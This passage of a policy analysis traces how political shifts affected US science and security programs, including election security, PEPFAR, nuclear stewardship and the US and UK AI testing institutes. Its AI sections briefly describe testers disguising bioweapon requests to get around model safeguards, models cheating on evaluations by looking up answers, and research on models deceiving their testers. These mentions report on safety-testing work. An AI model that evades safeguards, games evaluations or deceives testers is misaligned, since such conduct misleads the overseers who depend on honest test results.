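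Most of these grants were unrelated to elections, and many concerned access to science education for minority students. Nearly two dozen covered disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled equipment, and a scholarship program for future government cybersecurity staff. Misinformation research was a small part of the total, but NSF had named the topic and given a reason for excluding it, which makes the party label a better explanation than a general shortage of money.

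The cancellations ended work partway through. Maddy Jalbert, who was testing ways to counter false information online, lost a two-year fellowship after eight months, according to Eos (2025). Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. She told Zimmer and Miller (2025) that she had thought the grant was totally safe, and guessed that NSF had objected to the word "misinformation" in the abstract. If she was right, NSF was screening for vocabulary, which would give other researchers a reason to change the words they use.

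### Visa restrictions on foreign researchers

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. The internal memo behind the policy covered any foreign national "complicit in" censorship, not only officials, as well as their immediate families. That December, the State Department sent a cable instructing consular officers to check the work histories of skilled-worker visa applicants for fact-checking, content moderation, or work against misinformation. Officers who found any were to look for grounds to refuse the visa.

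Later that month Rubio barred five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, about penalties under European law. The other four worked for private organizations. They included Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who was living legally in the United States and had to get a court order to prevent his detention.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. It reported that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research, turned down public speaking or stopped attending conferences, and that a few planned to leave the country. The coalition suspended its in-person events in the United States, and members who were US citizens lost collaborators. These accounts come from a plaintiff that had to show harm, but they describe specific decisions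 and resemble what Kempner's respondents reported after 2003.

The government argued that the policy concerned only visas and that immigration law barred the court from reviewing it. On July 14 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalizing one side of a debate. On November 4 he granted the coalition's request to clarify the suspension's scope, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The case continues, and researchers deciding whether to travel must still consider that the government might win.

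### The 2026 midterm elections

CISA partly returned to election work before the vote. It held a call with state officials in August, 85 days before Election Day, and published a 13-page security plan on September 24. Officials told the Associated Press that the plan came too late (ABC News, *election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late*, 2026). Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms to test its systems, which CISA used to do for free.

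Some officials said CISA's support had continued. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said CISA had kept reviewing his state's public websites, and his office had hired one of the agency's departing election advisers. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency still offered free help to any office that asked, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026).

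Many state and local officials had become reluctant to work with the federal government on election security, according to the letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Parks (2026), in *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*, reported that voting officials feared the Department of Homeland Security might itself threaten the vote. They had reason to worry, because the department had given its new election post to Heather Honey, who had falsely claimed that Pennsylvania counted more ballots than voters in 2020. Money can't quickly restore that trust, since an election office that lets CISA test its network is giving the department a list of its weaknesses.

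On Election Day in 2024, CISA ran a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. In 2026 it was largely absent, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported limited threats that day. One quiet election is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because serious attacks are rare and some states had paid for replacements. Equipment problems in New York and Florida still set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. CISA used to respond to rumors of this kind on its website.

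## Technical programs that lasted through changes of party

The Cybersecurity Framework, a guide published by the federal agency NIST, has had support from both parties since 2014 and stayed in use while CISA was losing a third of its staff. Two older programs had similar support: nuclear stockpile stewardship, which maintains American nuclear weapons without test explosions, and PEPFAR, which pays for HIV treatment abroad. PEPFAR is the most informative of the three because it lost part of that support after about twenty years.

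### Nuclear stockpile stewardship

The United States carried out its 1,030th and last nuclear test, called Divider, in Nevada on September 23, 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn. The next year it told the Energy Department to find a way to maintain the weapons without exploding them.

Under the resulting program, engineers take weapons apart each year and inspect the pieces for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. Physicists compress plutonium in experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. They feed the measurements into supercomputer simulations, which they check against records of the old tests.

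In 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but he reserved the right to withdraw if the supreme national interest required it. A president could use that right sensibly only if someone reported when a weapon had become unreliable, so the weapons laboratories began sending an annual letter on the weapons' reliability. The first letters were only a few pages long, and several were unclassified.

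Congress made the assessment a legal duty in 2002. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires one every year for each type of weapon. The directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command must each assess the aspects they are responsible for. At Sandia, engineers present their findings to the director, and Sandia Lab News (2025) describes three independent teams that make their own assessments to catch anything the engineers missed. The director then signs a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments.

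The law also requires each official to state whether any problem can be resolved only by an underground test. The two secretaries may add comments but must pass the reports to the president unchanged, and the president must forward them to Congress. The laboratory directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories and are not political appointees, so they usually stay when a new president takes office.

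The arrangement has weaknesses. Outsiders can't check the letters, which are now mostly classified. A director whose budget comes from the government may also be tempted to exaggerate a problem that would bring in money, or to play down one that would embarrass the department. Having three laboratories and several review teams reduces that risk, but the government funds all of them.

The parties have disagreed sharply about nuclear weapons throughout the life of the stockpile stewardship program. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty 51 to 48, with only four Republicans voting for the treaty. Many opponents doubted that simulation could replace testing, but they had no reason to close the program, because it was the only source of evidence about whether the weapons worked while the testing moratorium lasted. The treaty's supporters needed the program to show that the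 country could do without tests.

Later disputes ended in bargains or in the loss of a single project. In 2010, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex to win Republican votes for an arms treaty with Russia. Congress stopped funding a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, but kept the wider program. The Energy Department's spending on nuclear weapons work rose from about $6.4 billion in fiscal 2010 to $15.3 billion in 2021 and $19.1 billion in 2024, under presidents of both parties. Those totals aren't adjusted for inflation and include new factories and rebuilt warheads, so they overstate the growth of the science.

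The ban on nuclear testing is less secure than the stewardship program. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The U.S. Code still requires the program's plan to set out ways of meeting technical challenges without nuclear testing.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

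The NIST Cybersecurity Framework began as a way around a partisan deadlock. In 2012 most Senate Republicans blocked a cybersecurity bill that the US Chamber of Commerce opposed. The bill set voluntary standards for power grids and other essential systems, but the Chamber expected them to become regulation. In February 2013 President Obama directed NIST by executive order to develop a framework with industry. NIST has no power to regulate companies.

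NIST asked for public comments two weeks later and then held open workshops. People who worked on the first version told Inside Cybersecurity that the order challenged industry at a time when few sectors understood the risk.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, issued in 2014, lists security outcomes under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A water company might find that it can detect a break-in but has no plan for restoring its pumps, and decide to fix that first. The framework doesn't specify what to buy and carries no penalties. It also gives managers, insurers and suppliers a common vocabulary, which explains the nickname in the title of NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success*.

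Congress wrote NIST's role into law in December 2014 and barred agencies from regulating companies with information the companies had given NIST for this work. That addressed the objection that had defeated the 2012 bill. Trump revoked many of Obama's orders, but in 2017 he issued one requiring federal agencies to use the framework. NIST notes that most other organizations still use it voluntarily. The agency made small revisions in 2018 and larger ones in 2024, under Biden, when it added a sixth heading to cover how organizations govern cybersecurity. PolicyRisk's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, a guide updated in May 2026, still describes the framework as the government's main voluntary guidance on cybersecurity.

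The framework is a document, so adoption is a better measure of its continuity than funding, but the adoption data are poor. In 2016 the research company Gartner estimated that 30% of American organizations used the framework and projected 50% by 2020. The projection doesn't show what happened, and GAO found in 2020 that most of the federal agencies overseeing critical industries had not determined how widely those industries used the framework. A document can also stay in force while the agency behind it loses staff, as NIST has since January 2025.

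### PEPFAR's first twenty years

President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, in January 2003. It delivers medicine on a very large scale, and for most of its history it published detailed quarterly data on testing and treatment. KFF's *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) reports a yearly appropriation of $1.9 billion in fiscal 2004 and $6 billion in 2026. The part that the United States spends directly, rather than through international funds, peaked at $5 billion in 2010, fell by more than $750 million over the next three years and then partly recovered.

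The program's main beneficiaries could not vote in American elections. In fiscal 2024 it supported treatment for 20.6 million people, mostly in Africa. American contractors and charities also benefited, as did religious groups that ran clinics.

Many Republicans wanted PEPFAR to prevent HIV by encouraging abstinence, while many Democrats favored condoms. Congress settled the matter by dividing up the money in the 2003 law, which recommended spending 55% on treatment and 20% on prevention, with at least a third of the prevention money going to abstinence programs. It made the treatment and abstinence shares compulsory from 2006. In 2008 it replaced the abstinence quota with "balanced funding" and required a report to Congress if a badly affected country spent too little on abstinence and fidelity. Each party could see its priority in the text, and Congress renewed the program for five years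 in 2008, 2013 and 2018.

### How the agreement ended

PEPFAR was next due for renewal in 2023. In May of that year, *Reassessing America's $30 Billion Global AIDS Relief Program* (Meisburger, 2023), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called it "an entirely Democrat-run program", citing political donations. In 2019 and 2020, 96% of the money that career employees of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, gave to federal campaigns went to Democrats. Of 302 donors at PEPFAR's three largest nonprofit partners, two gave to Republicans.

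Those figures show a real imbalance among employees who donated, but they leave out employees who gave nothing and don't show how the donors ran the program. Meisburger infers hiring discrimination by comparing the figures with a country split about evenly between the parties, but many federal aid officials worked in Washington, D.C., where Biden won 92% of the vote in 2020.

Other criticisms in the report had nothing to do with party and deserved an answer. Meisburger objected that PEPFAR had no plan for countries to take over the program, that it paid for 86% of Tanzania's HIV support, and that its high salaries drew doctors away from general care.

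The renewal stalled because opponents of abortion argued that PEPFAR might be supporting it through partner groups and through the Biden administration's language on reproductive health. US law already barred the use of foreign aid for abortion, and KFF's *PEPFAR’s Short-Term Reauthorization Sets an Uncertain Course for Its Long-Term Future* found that nobody had produced evidence of a violation. PEPFAR rewrote its strategy to clarify the disputed language, but the dispute continued.

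*The GOP's Foreign Policy Idiocracy*, by the political scientist Drezner, quotes a press report that Heritage and two anti-abortion groups had warned lawmakers that voting to renew PEPFAR without amendments would lower their scores on the groups' scorecards. A Republican who had supported PEPFAR for years now risked trouble in a primary by doing so again.

House Republicans refused to renew PEPFAR for five years without new restrictions, and some of its provisions lapsed on September 30, 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *PEPFAR Gets One-Year Renewal After Abortion Fight* (2024). These provisions include the rules reserving money for treatment and for orphans. Congress extended the provisions for one year in March 2024, and they lapsed again in March 2025. PEPFAR itself has no end date in law and can continue as long as Congress funds it.

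### PEPFAR in 2026

The executive branch did the most damage to PEPFAR. In January 2025 Trump froze nearly all foreign aid, then allowed PEPFAR to resume only certain "life-saving" services. The administration also dissolved USAID, which had run much of the program. Because the freeze covered aid of every kind, PEPFAR's party label can't have been the main cause of the freeze.

Republicans in Congress still defended PEPFAR's funding. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Senate Republicans had removed a $400 million cut to the program from a package of spending reductions. Christianity Today's *Congress Restores PEPFAR Funds in Last Minute Reprieve* (2025) credits months of advocacy by religious and global health groups for the reprieve. The next month, another Heritage author, Primorac (2025), called the program a "leftwing foreign aid entitlement" in *PEPFAR*.

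Nearly $1 billion of the money Congress provided remained unspent in late 2025, according to Talking Points Memo's *Cornyn Threatens to Block Trump Noms Over Unreleased PEPFAR Funds*. In July 2026 John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, threatened to hold up two ambassador nominees until the administration released the money. He relented a day later, after officials promised to commit the funds due to expire in September.

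For 2027 the president has proposed ending separate budget lines for individual diseases. House appropriators kept them but cut direct HIV spending by 8%, to $4.28 billion. KFF (2026) notes that they cut no other global health area with a specified amount.

The State Department is replacing the old program with agreements under which countries gradually take over the costs, as Meisburger had recommended. It had signed 36 by December 1, 2026. Cullinan's *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (2026) reports that Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the terms, mainly because Washington wanted sensitive health data. The United States said in September that it would phase out the $45 million a year it gives Namibia's HIV program, according to ABC News' *US phases out $45M annual support for Namibia HIV program* (2026). The administration has also refused further aid to South Africa,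 which has more people with HIV than any other country.

Nobody outside the government can say with confidence how patients have fared. The administration has collected 24 months of program data since 2025 but released only three months of it, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*. KFF found from that release that the number of people on treatment was stable in the summer of 2025, while testing and new enrollments had fallen significantly. Talking Points Memo cites a study that found two million fewer people on treatment in fiscal 2025, a drop of 10%. The two findings can't both describe the same patients over the same period, and the unreleased data might resolve the discrepancy.

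### Why some programs stay out of party conflict

Each of the usual explanations fits at least one of these programs. A better test of an explanation is whether a program that was damaged also had the advantage it cites.

| Explanation | Stewardship | Cybersecurity Framework | PEPFAR before 2023 | Damaged despite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense purpose | Yes | Partly | No | CISA |
| Industry demand | Yes, from contractors | Yes | Yes, from contractors | PEPFAR since 2025 |
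| Local jobs | Yes | Few | Few in the US | NCAR |
| Voluntary use | No | Yes, outside government | Yes, for partner countries | AHCPR's guidelines |
| No conflict with a party's economic interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | CISA's election work |

Its defense purpose probably helped stockpile stewardship last through changes of party, since neither party wants unreliable weapons. But CISA also has a security purpose, protecting the country from foreign hackers, and that did not spare it.

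Industry demand explains the framework's creation better than its survival under Trump, who could have ignored it with few consequences. Industry demand didn't protect PEPFAR either. PEPFAR's largest contractor, Chemonics, received $710 million in 2022, and Meisburger cited payments like that as an argument against the program.

Local jobs have won stewardship reliable supporters in Congress. Two of the three laboratories are headquartered in New Mexico, and the state's senators from both parties fought for their budgets. However, NCAR's jobs in Colorado may have made it a more attractive target when the president was quarreling with the state's governor. PEPFAR lasted twenty years even though few American jobs depended on it.

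Because the framework is voluntary, companies that dislike it can ignore it, which gives them one less reason to object. Britain's AI institute also relied on voluntary cooperation from companies, and it outlasted a change of government in 2024. But surgeons fought AHCPR's back pain guideline, even though doctors were free to ignore it, because insurers might follow it.

Of the five, the absence of economic conflict best explains why these programs differ from gun and climate research, whose findings can threaten the sales of whole industries. It can't explain PEPFAR's troubles, which began over abortion, or CISA's, which began over an election result. A broader version, that a program is safe until it offends an important group within a party, fits every case but is nearly circular, because the offense is often visible only after the program is in trouble.

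PEPFAR offended people in both parties from the start, and its history suggests that it survived because they could trade an abstinence quota for treatment money. Stewardship rested on a similar exchange between supporters and opponents of testing, and the framework on one between companies and the government. By 2023, groups that score lawmakers' votes had made PEPFAR's renewal a test of loyalty on abortion, which left Republicans little room to trade. PEPFAR's expiry date gave those groups an occasion to press their demand. The framework has no expiry date, and stewardship's mandate is permanent.

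Three programs known for lasting can't prove this account. To test it properly, researchers would need a list of technical programs drawn up before anyone knew which would survive, with a record of the bargains behind each.

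## Government AI safety testing in the United States and Britain

The US government's AI testing center is part of NIST. Unlike NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has a basis in law, the center exists only because the Commerce Department chose to create it. The center has had three names in three years, and it had three heads between April and July 2026. Britain opened a similar institute in the same month as the United States, and it has been much more stable.

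Both institutes test the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, often before public release. Testers might give a model a piece of software and see whether it can find a flaw and write code to exploit it. They also try to get around the model's safeguards, for example by disguising a request for help with a biological weapon. The developer can then fix the weaknesses the testers find, and officials get early warning of what hackers or terrorists may soon be able to do.

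### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The White House announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, during an international AI summit in Britain. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order telling NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. Elizabeth Kelly, one of his economic advisers, became the institute's director, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety.

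In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company and published the results. The U.S. institute also began chairing a taskforce on AI and national security, with experts from NIH and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The taskforce is still running, and according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

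President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office, and Kelly left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The plan threatened the institute more than most of NIST because the institute was little more than a year old and consisted mainly of new hires. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, and there is no good public count of how many left the institute.

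In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new terms to the institute's research partners, a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also dropped language encouraging members to look for models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, and to develop ways of labeling AI-generated content. Nobody seems to have surveyed the members since, as Kempner did after 2003, to find out whether they changed what they studied.

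Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security. He named no test or report by the institute that had censored anyone, so his complaint concerned its allegiance rather than its methods. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them. The center kept testing, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted that it would still evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems.

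The following month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the center more work, including testing frontier models for national security risks with American developers and evaluating Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes another task, helping government and industry prepare to respond when AI systems fail. The plan also called for the center to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models work internally and keeping them under control. The administration had removed the word "safety" from the center's name but was still requesting some of the research usually called AI safety. In the same plan, the White House also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its general guidance on AI risk.

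### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the center, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Department officials were less specific. They thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said they had picked someone else while he was still completing the hiring process, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

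The two accounts don't conflict, because the department gave no reason for changing its mind. Neither includes criticism of Burns's competence. If the *Post* is right, the White House rejected him for his connection with a company rather than a party, but the effect on recruitment could be similar. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to test a frontier model, and an expert who might want a government job now has to consider which employers could later disqualify them.

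The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five agreements are voluntary. Later that month the department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and did not explain why.

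On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave other agencies the leading role in testing cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out compulsory licensing. He asked the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but did not mention the testing center.

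A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal*'s story.

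The security argument has some merit, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks could help an attacker choose one. The argument is weaker for a report on safeguards that the developer has already repaired. Other officials told the *Journal* that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, so a struggle between agencies for control may also explain the pause.

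Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in June to let the center publish its research as far as possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the halt and the leadership changes. Both based much of their argument on competition with China, and Budd credited the center's reports with helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

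Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

### The "super intelligence" order

On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

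Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. The new official usage covers AI in general, so readers can no longer tell from the term alone which kind of system a federal document is about. The center's earlier guidance documents have numbers such as "NIST AI 800-2", but its newest is numbered "SP 2400-801", so someone who searches for "AI" could miss the later documents.

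The administration presented the order alongside a voluntary safety agreement with leading AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. The testing center would be an obvious choice to do the checking, since it already has agreements with several developers.

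Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, after meeting company leaders (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). A month later, the Associated Press reported that officials at the testing center, which is still formally part of NIST, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

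Critics fear that political staff could now alter or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen. But an informal arrangement has no written rule about who may change a report, and outsiders would find it hard to discover that someone had changed one.

### The center's duties under three names

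The 2023 entries below come from the White House's announcement of the institute and its early agreements. The other two columns come from the Commerce Department's 2025 statement and NIST's current web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Duty | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 | CAISSI, from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
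| Guidelines and best practices | For safety, security and testing | For measuring and improving security | Same |
| Voluntary industry standards | Yes | Yes, with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Yes, with "NIST staff" |
| Voluntary testing agreements | Yes | Yes, focused on "demonstrable risks" | Same |
| Joint work with other agencies | Yes | Yes | Same |
| Technical guidance for regulators | Yes | Dropped | Not restored |
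| Labeling AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped | Not restored |
| Reducing discrimination by algorithms | Yes | Dropped | Not restored |
| Comparing American and foreign systems | Not listed | Added | Same |
| Finding backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not listed | Added | Same |
| Work with other countries | Sharing research with peer institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of standards | Same |

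Almost all the change in the center's stated duties happened in 2025. The 2025 and 2026 lists each have six duties, and the newer list differs only in replacing "AI" with "SI" and no longer naming NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the second renaming did not change the center's stated work.

The 2025 renaming from institute to center brought larger changes. The center kept the testing but dropped social questions such as discrimination. The original institute was also supposed to write technical guidance that regulators could use, but the center is now supposed to guard against regulation by foreign governments. This matters for testing because a regulator can make a company act on a bad result, while the center can only recommend that it do so.

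Neither of the later lists mentions AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, the main concern of alignment research. The demonstrable risks given as examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which all involve people misusing AI. But the words "such as" allow for other risks, and the center has looked beyond these three. Its research blog covers models that cheat on evaluations, for instance by looking up an answer instead of solving the problem. Such cheating can make a test score meaningless, so even a tester interested only in hacking has to study it.

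### Applying the five measures

The institute's regular funding has been steady. Congress provided up to $10 million in its 2024 spending law, and the Associated Press gives the same yearly figure for 2026. Since 2024, however, the number of companies with testing agreements has risen from two to five, and the models have become much more capable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety research.

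Staffing is harder to judge. Turnover at the top has been very high, and the Associated Press reports departures below that level too. But Christiano was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, and Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Keeping those specialists probably matters more for the testing itself than keeping a director, although the director matters more when someone has to argue with the White House over whether to publish.

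The publication record is better than some news coverage suggests. The Associated Press wrote on November 8 that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but a list of publications kept by NIST contains several from after the June halt:

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | July 17 | Chinese model from Z.ai |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July | Chinese model from Moonshot AI |
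| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After August 14 | Chinese model from Z.ai |
| Key practices for incident readiness | Autumn | Accidents during training and testing |
| Draft on measuring uplift | November 24 | Methods |

The last item is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the difference that AI makes to what a person can do. To measure it, researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only one group use an AI model, and compare the groups' success rates. Officials can learn more about the danger from this than from testing the model on biology questions, because a model can answer those well and still be of little help to someone doing laboratory work.

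NIST has also published related work under its own name. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which covered harm from AI systems' "unintended actions" as well as from misuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft classification of attacks on AI systems.

The list has no full evaluation of an American model from after the halt, but it has none from the year before the halt either. In September 2025 the center described flaws it had found in an OpenAI agent, which the company had already fixed. The other evaluations it published under the CAISI name, such as those of DeepSeek's models and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, were of Chinese models and included American ones mainly for comparison. The last full public reports on American models date from 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety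 Institute.

The June halt may have changed public reporting less than it appeared to. The first evaluation of a Chinese model appeared within six weeks of the halt, so officials either exempted Chinese models or soon relaxed the instruction. It may still have stopped reports on American models that the center was planning under its new agreements, and those would have left no public record.

The center's reports on Chinese models are its nearest equivalent to a data series. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places American and Chinese models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model 400 points above one that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Readers of the series can see whether that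 gap of about six months is growing or shrinking.

The center's first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Khanna cites a news report that the latest evaluations no longer include such results. This omission is odd because the administration had asked for them in the AI Action Plan.

A later government could publish some of the missing American results if the center has kept the results of its internal tests. But companies replace their models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, so any test the center missed probably can't be run later.

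The institutional measure is also mixed. The center has more partners than it did in 2024. It works with the companies and the national security taskforce, and has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for other agencies, test AI systems before the government buys them. But no statute authorizes the center, although members of both parties have proposed one, and neither the companies nor other agencies have to follow its advice.

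Its influence on major decisions also appears small. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the center had only a peripheral role in both decisions, though Fall received a briefing on the Anthropic model's capabilities and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and a few others with access to the president had the most influence. Even if the center does good technical work on time and with a full budget, the people deciding what to do about a model may largely ignore it.

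### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. That November, Sunak turned it into Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the summit where the United States announced its own institute. Labour kept the UK institute after winning the general election in July 2024.

Labour kept UK AISI by choice, as it was willing to drop other plans it inherited. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative plans for computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it later revived. Keeping the institute was an easy choice because Labour had supported AI testing in opposition and had promised to make companies share their test results with the government. Britain has not yet had an incoming government that disliked the institute, which would be a harder test of its continuity.

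In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study how criminals use AI for fraud and child abuse. The announcement came three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, so the government may have made the change partly to please the Trump administration.

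The British renaming resembled the American one that followed in June. Both governments dropped the word "safety", which was associated with content moderation and social harms, and both moved toward national security. But UK AISI also expanded its alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million for outside researchers. The institute also studies whether models might deceive the people testing them, and how to limit the damage if a model can't be trusted. The American center has touched on some of these subjects, but it has no comparable grant program.

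UK AISI also has far more money. The Associated Press puts the US center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which would make the British budget about $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding, which would be almost $90 million if the center's funding is counted as $15 million, including the loan. UK AISI itself has given a figure of £66 million a year. Transformer also says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the center.

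Partisan relabeling can't explain most of the gap between the American and British institutes, because it opened while Biden was president. Britain had committed £100 million before Congress provided its first $10 million. Lawmakers of both parties were slow to fund the American institute, and the Trump administration inherited a small office.

The companies' own reports show the results of the extra money. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from the American center. The companies decide what to include, and the center may have shared findings privately, so its testers may have found vulnerabilities that the reports omit. But most of the government findings the public can currently read on new American models are British.

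UK AISI is not legally independent either. It is part of a government department, has no regulatory powers, and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These connections seem to have given the institute influence without stopping it from publishing. This somewhat supports the view that closer ties to the White House could help the American center, though the British arrangement is public and UK AISI has a budget large enough to make its expertise hard to ignore.

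### Whether renaming preserved the work

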